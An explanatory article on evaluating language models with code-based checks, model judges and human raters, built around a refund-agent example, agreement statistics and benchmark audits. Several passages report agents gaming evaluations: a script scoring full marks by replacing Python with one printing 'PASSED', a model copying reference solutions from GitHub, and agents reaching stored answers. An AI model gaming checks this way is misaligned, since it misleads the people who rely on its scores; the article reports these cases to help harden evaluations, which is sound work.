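# Choosing between code-based, model-judged and human evaluation of language models

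## What are the three ways to evaluate a language model's output?

A large language model is a program that has learned to respond to text by training on very large amounts of it. The same model can answer one customer well and mislead the next, and a small change to its instructions can alter its behaviour in ways its developers did not intend. Developers evaluate models by collecting and scoring their outputs, so that they can find faults, track quality or choose between models. They can score the outputs with a program that applies a fixed rule, with a second language model, or with human reviewers.

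*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 research papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. About 95% of them scored outputs with a formula. Scoring by a language model rose from under 1% of papers before 2023 to 46% in 2025, overtaking scoring by people, which fell from 51% to 43%. The analysis excludes tasks such as writing software, where a program can verify the output by running it, so it is weak evidence of how common that kind of check is.

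Suppose a customer writes to a shop, annoyed that an $80 jacket arrived torn. The shop's support agent is a language model that can use software tools. It verifies the customer's identity, looks up the returns policy, books a refund and sends a reply explaining what happens next. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines a test for a very similar situation.

### Code-based checks and automatic metrics

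A code-based check is a program that scores an output by a fixed rule. In Anthropic's sketch, the program checks after the conversation that the ticket's status is "resolved" and the refund's status is "processed". It also checks the log of tool calls to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. The program doesn't rely on what the agent wrote to the customer, because a model can write that the money is on its way without having booked a refund.

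*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of customer-service agents built around checks of this sort. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent reads and changes a mock database as they talk. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses the airline part of that test, with 50 cases about bookings, cancellations, refunds and compensation. The agent scores zero on a case unless the database ends in exactly the state that the correct actions would have produced and the agent has told the customer every fact the case requires. A language model also scores compliance with the airline's policy, but that score has zero weight, so an agent could get full marks after breaking a rule if doing so left no trace in the database.

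Other code-based checks run unit tests on generated software or search a reply for a required phrase. The simplest checks compare an answer with a reference answer, a known good answer stored in advance. In an overview of evaluation methods, Sebastian Raschka gives the example of MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, where the program only has to compare the letter the model chose with the correct one. For free-form answers in mathematics, the program first extracts the final result, then compares it with the stored one.

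An automatic metric also uses a program and a stored text, but it measures similarity instead of testing a condition as a code-based check does. BLEU, devised for translation, scores the overlap in wording between an output and a reference text. BERTScore compares numerical representations of their meaning. Raschka criticizes BLEU for ignoring synonyms, which is a problem in the refund example. If the stored reply is "We have returned $80 to your card", then "Your account has been credited with the full price" scores badly, while "We have not returned $80 to your card" scores very well.

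### Model judges

A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to score, compare or criticise another model's output. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where J is the judge, x is what it evaluates, C is the context it is given and ŷ is its verdict. The context usually includes a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Under Anthropic's rubric for the refund, the judge checks whether the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. Nobody knows how to write a fixed rule that checks the first two.

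Under this definition, the judge has only x and C to go on, apart from what it learned in training. If x is the text of the reply, the judge cannot check whether the refund exists. A survey by You et al. covers newer judges that can check such facts by querying a database or rerunning a step before they decide.

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores each output on its own. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested the same judge models with several pointwise formats. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", or were asked whether the response was good, with the probability of "yes" used as the score. The models also compared each response with one from a fixed baseline model. The choice of format mattered nearly as much as the choice of judge model.

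In pairwise scoring, the judge chooses the better of two outputs. Their order can sway the choice, so Han and Kim (2026, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*) showed every pair in both orders and counted a win only when both verdicts named the same system. Their five judges gave consistent results in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the judge.

Pointwise and pairwise results are not always consistent. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may score one output 5 and another 4, yet not prefer the first when comparing them directly. It may also prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Either format can be reference-based, meaning that the judge also gets a reference answer. For the refund, that might be a reply by an experienced member of staff. A reference helps when the judge doesn't know enough to decide alone, but the verdict then depends on the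 quality and variety of the references.

### Human ratings

A human rating is a score or preference that a person gives. A person who reads the whole refund exchange can notice things that no rule or rubric covers, such as an unanswered question from the customer about whether to send the jacket back. Human raters use much the same formats as model judges. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers on longer generated texts and found yes-or-no judgments in 26% of them. Pairwise choices, labelled scales and numeric scales each appeared in a little over a fifth. Human evaluations tend to be small, with a median of three raters and 170 outputs among the papers that gave these numbers.

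Who the raters are varies a good deal more:

- **Experts** have training in the subject. For *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of translation quality, 35 professional translators had first to pass an editing test and an interview, and three of them rated each passage. A larger pool of 82 assessors rated the same material, pointwise and side by side.
- **Crowdworkers** are people whom researchers recruit online and pay by the task or the hour. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) drew on 428 of them through the platform Prolific, at $16 an hour. Three people compared each pair of outputs, and the majority decided.
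- **Users** rate what they asked for themselves. On the website of Arena (2026) people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer; by June 2026 it had more than 82 million votes. Raschka warns that such voters may reward style over correctness. A shop's equivalent is the thumbs-down button, and Anthropic describes that kind of feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems.

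### Measuring a model judge against people

Before a model judge can replace human raters, evaluators need to measure how often the two disagree. They do this with a calibration set, a group of outputs that both the people and the judge have rated. Here is an invented set of 100 refund replies, with the human verdicts treated as correct.

| | People: good | People: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
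| Judge: pass | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Judge: fail | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Agreement is how often two raters give the same verdict, here 72 + 12 out of 100, or 84%. This is only slightly better than the 80% that a judge would reach by passing everything unread.

Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ). In the table, people call 80% of the replies good and the judge passes 80%. Two raters who independently approved replies at those rates would both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.50, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge that passes everything gets 0. The gap between agreement and kappa can be large in real data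 too. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a medical dataset with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

Both figures blend two kinds of error that sensitivity and specificity keep apart. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, 72 of 80 or 90%. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails, 12 of 20 or 60%. This judge rarely rejects a good reply and lets through two bad ones in five. (Where a judge's job is to detect failures, the roles swap, and sensitivity is the share of bad outputs it catches.)

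*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on how common bad outputs are. If only 5% of replies are bad, the same judge, with the same 90% and 60% rates, has a higher agreement of 88.5% but a lower kappa of 0.29. The paper concludes that judges should be chosen by their accuracy against the truth, not by agreement measures. That seems right for checking whether a refund followed the policy. It is less convincing for tone, where people disagree and there may be no single truth.

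### Single verdicts, averages and rankings

How good a judge has to be depends on what the evaluation is for. If the shop wants to stop bad replies before they go out, it needs correct verdicts on individual replies, and the judge in the table is poorly suited to that. The judge would let eight of the 20 bad replies reach customers, and eight of the 20 replies it held back would have been fine.

If the shop wants only an average, such as the share of good replies last month, errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the table they cancel completely, with the judge passing 80% of replies when 80% are good, but this judge's errors cancel only at that share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general relation. If a judge has sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀, and the true share of good outputs is θ, the expected pass rate is (q₀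 + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀). For this judge that is 0.5θ + 0.4, which is too high when fewer than 80% of replies are good and too low when more than 80% are. An agent whose replies are good half the time would get 65%, and one whose replies are good 95% of the time would get 87.5%.

Ranking agents requires even less accuracy from a judge, since only the order has to be right. For example, two judges might score 100 replies from each of three agents, A, B and C. The steady judge has the error rates from the table for every agent. The biased judge makes no mistakes on A or C but passes everything B writes.

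| Agent | Good replies | Steady judge passes | Its wrong verdicts | Partial judge passes | Its wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 13 | 90 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 16 | 100 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 65 | 25 | 50 | 0 |

The steady judge gets 54 of 300 verdicts wrong but ranks the agents correctly, while the partial judge gets only 20 wrong but puts B first. Gera and colleagues argue that the accuracy of a ranking depends on how a judge's errors are distributed across systems, which an error count does not show. According to the theory in *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), a judge that behaves the same way towards every system is enough to recover the true order in pass-or-fail scoring, but not when there are three or more grades. For instance, a judge that marks middling replies almost as high as excellent ones will favour an agent that produces many middling replies.

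Both patterns occur in practice. Han and Kim had five judges rate 4,000 pairs of responses from nine systems, and each pair also had one user's vote. Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had kappas of only 0.27 and 0.30 with the votes, yet they ordered just two of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the human ranking. GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, ordered 15 differently. The kappas are low partly because one user's vote is a noisy standard and because the judges could declare ties, which the voters in the sample had not done. Still, without human votes for comparison, a team would not have known whether its judge ranked the systems as people did.

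*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) observes that a judge can match a human ranking more easily when the systems are many and varied, whereas practitioners often compare a few strong ones. A judge can also make systems look closer than they are. The steady judge shrinks the ten-point gap between A and B to five, and detecting a gap half the size takes roughly four times as many outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats scoring one system and comparing several as separate tasks. For comparisons, it asks evaluators to justify using one calibration set for all the systems, because the judge's error rates may differ between systems.

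### Four constraints on the choice

The type of task determines whether a fixed rule can capture success. A rule can check whether a refund was booked, but not whether an explanation was considerate. Access to raters matters too, since almost any careful reader can assess a reply about a jacket, while a medical or legal answer may need a specialist with little time. Volume matters because one person can read 50 replies a week but only a small fraction of 50,000 a day. How much error the shop can accept depends on the harm a wrong verdict could do, so it can accept more for a clumsy apology than for a payment to the wrong account.

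## Which tasks can code check?

A program can check a task if someone can state success as a condition on the output or on the state the agent leaves behind. That is possible for a booked refund but not for a considerate reply, because nobody can list all the considerate wordings in advance. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends choosing the method by the form of the output, with fixed rules for structured outputs such as data records and code, and a rubric for open-ended prose. That is a good first guide, but many outputs have some requirements that a program can check and others that it can't, such as a summary that must be clear and stay under 200 words.

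### Conditions that a program can test

Unit tests run software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, uses unit tests to score models. Each problem gives a model the description of a fault and the project's code from before the developers fixed it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The model writes a change to the code (a patch) without seeing the tests. A program then runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed, along with regression tests, which passed before and should still pass. A problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

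Exact matching against a reference answer works when there is only one correct form, such as a category label. Numbers usually need a tolerance. Anthropic found that the grader for CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". A tolerance of 0.01 would have allowed it.

A schema check tests the form of a structured output, such as whether a data record has all the required fields and a number where one is expected. It takes little compute and needs no stored answer, but a record can pass even if every value is wrong.

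Checks of the final state, like the one on the refund, also work for other kinds of agent. WebArena, which tests agents that use websites, confirms an order by checking the shop's records rather than the confirmation page. OSWorld gives agents a whole computer to operate, and its scripts inspect files, application settings and databases afterwards.

### Preparing a task for code

Some tasks seem to need a judge only because nobody has written down the right answers. Suppose the shop wants a model to read suppliers' invoices and record the supplier, date and total. At first a person or a model judge has to check the entries for each invoice. If a bookkeeper records the correct values for 200 invoices once, a program can compare every later model's output with them. The bookkeeper also has to decide which differences don't matter, as in this invented invoice.

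| Field | Stored answer | Model's output | Exact match | Match under prepared rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Harlow Print Ltd | Harlow Print Ltd. | Fail | Pass (ignore punctuation) |
| Date | 2026-03-04 | 4 March 2026 | Fail | Pass (compare as dates) |
| Total | 1,250.00 | 1250 | Fail | Pass (compare as numbers) |
| Invoice number | 20871 | 20817 | Fail | Fail |

Exact matching marks all four entries wrong, though only the invoice number is incorrect. The team should decide what counts as a match before it sees the model's mistakes, or it may start excusing them.

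The stored answers cover only those 200 invoices, so the program can use them to compare models but not to catch errors on new invoices. To check a new invoice, it has to use conditions that need no stored answer, such as whether the items add up to the total.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) required much more preparation. For each problem in SWE-bench Verified, language models wrote a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the new code must do on every permitted input. For a problem about a chart that cut off part of its data, the specification requires the frame to contain every plotted point and to touch the outermost point on each side. Software can then verify a proof that the code meets the specification, instead of trying a few inputs.

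With these specifications, Claude Opus 4.8 solved about 95% of the problems, compared with 85% without them. It did no better than 85% when it had to write its own, and only 56% of those passed an audit. Most that failed left out some of the required behaviour. The models that wrote the good specifications had the developers' own fix to work from. Preparation makes a task easy to check with code, but someone still has to know what a correct answer is and specify it completely.

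### Good answers that fail

A code-based check fails a good answer that its writer didn't foresee. Anthropic describes a task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. In an airline case from τ²-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that got the customer a better booking, and the check scored this as a failure. Adding the file path to the instructions fixes the Terminal-Bench task. The airline case is harder to fix because the airline might not want its agents to use the loophole, and a person has to decide whether they should.

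Faults like these are common even in benchmarks that experts have screened. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. The audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentions, so a working fix with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the audit found roughly 82 faulty problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty.

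SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, had similar trouble. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 tasks and sorted them by their main defect:

| Main defect | Tasks | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 141 | Good work fails |
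| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Good work fails |
| Fault in the grading program or its environment | 247 | Good work fails |
| Tests miss part of the required change | 34 | Bad work passes |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 22 | Task becomes too easy |
| Other | 21 | Mixed |

The figure of 247 tasks overstates the problem. Most of those tasks needed only a change to their grading files, such as running fewer irrelevant tests, and many may never have produced a wrong grade. Still, false failures matter more as agents improve. Claude Opus 5 fails only about four of the 642 remaining tasks, so a handful of broken tests would lower its score more than its own mistakes do.

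Dan and colleagues validated each rewritten instruction by having an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution write code from the new text alone. They kept the rewrite only if that code passed the hidden tests. Other teams could copy this method.

Exact matching is especially likely to reject acceptable answers when the text can vary. *FLOWSTEP* (Huang, Lin and Kashiwa, 2026) cites an earlier study of a model that suggests the next step in an automated software process. Of the 384 suggestions examined that didn't match what the developer had written, only 159 were genuinely incorrect. The others had minor issues.

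### Bad answers that pass

Tests cover a limited number of inputs, and a faulty program may handle all of them correctly. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A correct patch had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

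To find out how often this happens, Yu and colleagues used a language model to strengthen the tests for SWE-bench Verified. The model wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the original tests never ran. It also wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then added tests to catch them. Of the 11,041 patches by 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger ones. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

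Ma and colleagues got a higher figure with a different method. Language models looked for inputs on which a passing patch behaved differently from the developers' fix, and the share of problems solved fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. That is about 134 of 425 passing patches, or 32%. (The paper's own figure of 26.8% is the drop as a share of all 500 problems.)

Both rates could be too high, because a patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be right. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of this problem. In one, people inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. When the same study ran every test the projects' developers had written, without generating new ones, 68 of 877 passing patches (8%) failed. The true rate of false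 passes on SWE-bench Verified is therefore probably between 8% and a third, depending on the agents and on how strictly one reads each problem.

Other tests do much better. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 patches that passed its tests but differed from the stored solution, and submitted them to the full hidden tests of LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. Only four (1.9%) failed. The benchmark's tests came from programming contests, whose organisers write them to catch wrong solutions, whereas SWE-bench's came from developers confirming one fix they had just written. A team that borrows existing tests should therefore ask what they were written for.

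Adding tests solves only part of the problem. As Wu and colleagues point out, if an output must pass every test, a new test can only shrink the set of outputs that pass. It therefore can't lower specificity or raise sensitivity, and it will lower sensitivity if it depends on details of the reference solution. For 53 of the 500 problems, Yu and colleagues found such tests among the ones they had added, and revised or removed them before the main evaluation.

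Having a model write all the tests is even riskier. In one benchmark that Wu and colleagues describe, for 59% of tasks the best system wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed on the correct fix. The tests for only 9% of tasks also correctly accepted or rejected every patch in a larger sample.

An agent can also pass by interfering with the check or copying the answer. The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests in the same environment where the agent had worked. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks without editing any source code, by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". While they were repairing the benchmark, a model with internet access copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those again once they blocked the site. They now cut off the internet and test each patch in a fresh copy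 of the environment.

### Similarity to a reference text

Before model judges, researchers mostly scored free text with automatic metrics. BLEU counts how many short runs of words in the output also occur in the reference text. If pₙ is the share of the output's n-word runs that match, the usual version is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), for an output of c words and a reference of r words.

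In the earlier example, the stored reply is "We have returned $80 to your card". For the output "We have not returned $80 to your card", the four shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, and BLEU is 0.59. The correct reply "Your account has been credited with the full price" shares only one word and no two-word run with the stored reply, so it scores 0.

ROUGE-1 measures the overlap of single words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. BERTScore compares words using numbers that represent each word's meaning in context. This helps with synonyms, but a wrong answer on the right subject still resembles a right one. In *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a test of models on Greek school examinations, BERTScore gave 0.70 to a completely wrong mathematics answer. Each model's average BERTScore fell between 64% and 71%, while the averages from a model judge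 varied far more.

Open-ended tasks have many good answers, and a reference text is only one of them. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) cites a large 2022 comparison which concluded that metrics that measure overlap with a reference correlate poorly with human ratings even in translation, where the source text limits the choices. *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) found that, for answers to statistics problems, every model judge matched human scores much more closely than any traditional metric did.

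Overlap metrics agree better with human grades where good answers resemble each other. *BenGER* (2026) tested them on 45 answers to German legal problems that people had graded without knowing who wrote them. BLEU correlated with the grades at 0.70, ROUGE at 0.68 and METEOR at 0.72, while a metric based on the meaning of whole sentences correlated at only 0.32. The graders also worked from a reference solution, which partly explains the result, and 45 answers is a small sample. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), ROUGE-L was one of only two automatic metrics that tracked the scores of either the human rater or the model judge. Controllers use standard phrases, which probably helps. But BLEU-1, which also counts single words, did badly on the same outputs, so a team can't assume that every overlap metric will work.

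*BLEUBERI* (2025) found that BLEU agreed with human preferences about general instructions nearly as well as models trained to predict those preferences, and that more reference answers improved its agreement. A metric like BLEU may also be the best option for a language that models handle badly. For translations into Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers of a 2025 translation contest fell back on chrF++, which compares characters as well as words, because trained metrics work poorly for those languages (*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, 2025).

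Even a metric that gives misleading scores may put systems in roughly the right order. *What Comes Next?* (2026) scored 32 setups for continuing stories. On a ten-point scale, BERTScore placed them all between 8.0 and 9.1, while a panel of three model judges gave scores from 3.3 to 9.4. The two rankings still had a correlation of 0.70. This shows agreement with model judges rather than people, but it suggests that BERTScore could be an inexpensive first comparison of systems that differ a lot.

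### Code-based checks beside a model judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of using fixed checks alongside a model judge in systems that improve their own instructions. Nine of the ten test suites cover contract and compliance review. In the tenth, a model rates the quality of code in 54 repositories.

In each round, one model diagnoses why the agent failed certain cases, and another drafts a small edit to the agent's instructions. A program then applies four fixed checks. It limits the number of edits and the number of added examples, searches for text that tells the agent to use tools, and confirms that the edited instructions still ask for the same output format. A model judge reads whatever passes. If the judge approves, the system applies the edit and reruns the test suite. Writing S for the current instructions and p for the edit, the rules are:

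- apply p only if M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1
- keep p only if R(S + p) ≥ R(S)

Here M is the result of the fixed checks, T is the judge's verdict and R is the pass rate on the cases used for development. The judge can reject an edit that the program accepts, but it can't overturn a rejection by the program.

Over about 50 rounds, the fixed rules led to 13 rejections or reversals. Six of these involved edits that the judge had approved but that then lowered the pass rate, in one suite from 88.9% to 33.3%. The judge was given only the text of each edit, which didn't show how the agent would behave.

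The code-quality suite shows the same weakness. A judge scored a service 4 out of 5 for robustness, although it never released the memory it used and would crash under sustained load. A human expert gave it 1, and running the service under load would have exposed the fault. Another component that leaked memory got 4 from the judge and 2 from the expert. The judge also praised a program for "defensive" error handling when the program was silently discarding its errors.

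The code also had errors. In an early version, an edit replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning scores. The program silently entered a 3 for each missing score. Since 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken instructions. Another rule passed a quotation only if at least half of the distinct words in the quotation and the reference passage combined appeared in both. Some correct quotations failed because they left out standard wording, which still counted in the total. Early runs also let some agents reach the stored answers, which inflated their scores.

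Wahi's evidence supports running the program first and letting its rejections stand, but it comes from a field report, not a controlled comparison, so it can't show how much the checks improved the agents. All the models came from one family. A model calibrated against human scores supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 repositories. Most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run. The rule about pass rates is also not fully independent of the judge, because model judges decide some of the passes that the program counts.

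## How closely do model judges match experts on open-ended tasks?

Model judges became popular after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. The experts and GPT-4 each compared pairs of chatbot answers to 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups, in eight categories that ranged from creative writing to mathematics.

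That figure is for one judge on one set of questions, and it doesn't carry over to other tasks. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports results for 21 newer judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the set that Zheng and colleagues wrote, the judges' kappas fell between 0.38 and 0.51. (If two verdicts are equally likely, 80% agreement is a kappa of 0.6.) The same judges scored from 0.62 to 0.90 on RewardBench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which of two answers is correct. The order of the judges also changed from one benchmark to the next, so a team can't simply pick the judge that did best on somebody else's task.

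### Agreement across 20 language tasks

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, collected 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already rated. They gave 11 models the same instructions as the human raters wherever those instructions had survived. For ratings in categories they calculated kappa, and for grades they calculated Spearman's correlation, which compares the order in which two raters place the items. GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.28 and a correlation of 0.50, but the averages hide enormous differences between tasks:

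| What the judge rated | Measure | GPT-4o | One person against the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instructions | Kappa | 0.84 | – |
| The same, when the worse answer is made to look attractive | Kappa | 0.58 | – |
| Whether a summary is faithful to its source | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Quality of English–German translations (2020) | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
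| Chat replies about a given topic | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of medical replies | Kappa | 0.01 | – |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The last column shows how well one human rater matches the combined verdict of all the raters. On recipes, GPT-4o matched that verdict more closely than a typical human rater did.

Every model did worst on safety. Many refused to answer or gave an explanation instead of a verdict, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced those responses with random verdicts. Random verdicts pull kappa towards zero but can't explain a value well below zero, so the models must also have judged some conversations quite differently from people.

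All the models' judgments matched people's more closely on human-written text than on model-written text. This is a problem for model evaluation, though the two groups of datasets also contain different tasks, which could explain some of the gap. Asking the models to reason first, showing them examples or rewording the instructions did not consistently improve agreement.

Agreement also depends on who the human raters are. Models in this study correlated better with non-experts than with experts. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found the opposite for one judge, whose scores for 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with crowdworkers.

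The models in the table date from 2024, and current ones would probably score higher. But the 21 newer judges' scores still vary widely between tasks.

### Grades on a fixed scale

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic as pointwise judges on four kinds of output that experts had graded. The models used the experts' own rubrics. Error was the average gap between the judge's grade and the experts' grade, as a fraction of the scale, so an error of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 6 is about a quarter of a point.

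| Output | Number | Error of the five judges | Error of non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays by school students | 235 | 0.12 to 0.14 | 0.16 |
| A model's answers to specialist biology questions | 48 | 0.12 to 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Models' responses to harmful requests | 596 | 0.10 to 0.15 | – |
| Records of agents trying to order DNA | 70 | 0.04 to 0.11 | – |

RAND's summary gives a different range, 9 to 25 percentage points, for how much the judges outperformed weaker model judges in the tests on DNA orders and harmful requests. This range is easy to misread as the judges' error.

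The non-experts were a small pilot group of three administrative assistants, who graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants, who graded the biology answers. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, Dev and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than the assistants' on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology. Only the difference on essays was statistically significant. Three people per task are too few to show how non-experts in general would do, but the result suggests that hiring untrained raters for such work may not improve accuracy.

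A low average error can mislead in the same way as high agreement, because a judge that gives every essay a middling grade will have a fairly low error if most essays deserve that grade.

### Tasks on which experts disagree

Tone and professional judgment are harder to assess because experts often disagree about them. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts and three models rated the conversations on 21 dimensions from four published or new rating schemes. The main model judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

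The judge's kappa with the experts ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across dimensions, with a median of 0.60. The median kappa between experts was 0.58. This comparison somewhat favors the judge, because Kumar and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than one person's rating, but compared the experts with each other in pairs.

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, ran a similar comparison on business decisions. Forty-seven professionals wrote 413 questions from cases they knew first-hand, each with a checklist of what a good answer should cover. Six models answered every question. Two experts graded each answer with the checklist and a general rubric, and ranked the six answers to each question. DeepSeek V4-Pro, as the model judge, did the same.

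Arnal and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The coefficient was only 0.34 between two experts ranking the same answers, compared with 0.47 between the judge and an individual expert and 0.54 between the judge and the experts' average. By this measure, the judge seems to match an expert better than a second expert does.

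Its scores were less reassuring because they exaggerated the differences between models. The judge put all six models in the right order, but its scores for the best and weakest were 1.82 points apart, while the experts' were 1.10 apart. It gave the best model, Fable 5, an average of 4.54 out of 5 on the rubric, compared with 4.14 from experts, and the weakest, Mistral Large, 2.72, compared with 3.04. The steady judge in the refund example instead made agents look more alike than they were.

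Arnal and colleagues attribute the judge's high correlations to this stretching, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Kendall's coefficient depends only on the order of the scores, which stretching doesn't change. It seems more likely that the judge's rankings are less noisy than those of individual experts. A judge can be more consistent than any one expert and still err consistently in one direction. This judge would have worked well for choosing between the six models, but it would have been misleading about whether a model meets a fixed standard, since it credited Mistral Large with 27% of the checklist items and the experts credited it with 38%.

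### Order, length and related models

Evaluators can detect some of a judge's errors by changing one feature at a time that has no bearing on the quality of the outputs. To test for position bias, they show the judge the same pair of answers in both orders. Zheng and colleagues made this test deliberately hard by generating both answers with the same model. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. When the order changed the verdict, all three usually favoured the answer shown first.

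Studies of current judges seem to disagree about position bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five judges from 2026 and concluded that the bias had almost disappeared. But in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs, and swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts when they weren't allowed to declare a tie.

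Part of the difference comes from the judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the two positions almost equally often, while the small model Qwen 3 8B chose one of them about 69% of the time. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that, on a set of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that changed with the order of the summaries, compared with 142 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In 794 of its 908, Haiku picked whichever summary came second.

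*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found position bias strongest when two answers are nearly equal in quality. A judge with no good reason to prefer either answer still has to choose, and a ban on ties makes this worse. So a judge may pass a swap test on easy pairs but fail it on the close comparisons that a team most needs to settle.

Han and Kim counted a win only when it held in both orders, which stops a judge from favouring a system because of where its answers appear. This doubles the cost and doesn't show which answer is better when the verdicts conflict, so if half the verdicts flip, half the comparisons end as ties. Zheng and colleagues also tried putting three examples of good judgments in the prompt, which raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. They warned that greater consistency doesn't necessarily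 mean greater accuracy.

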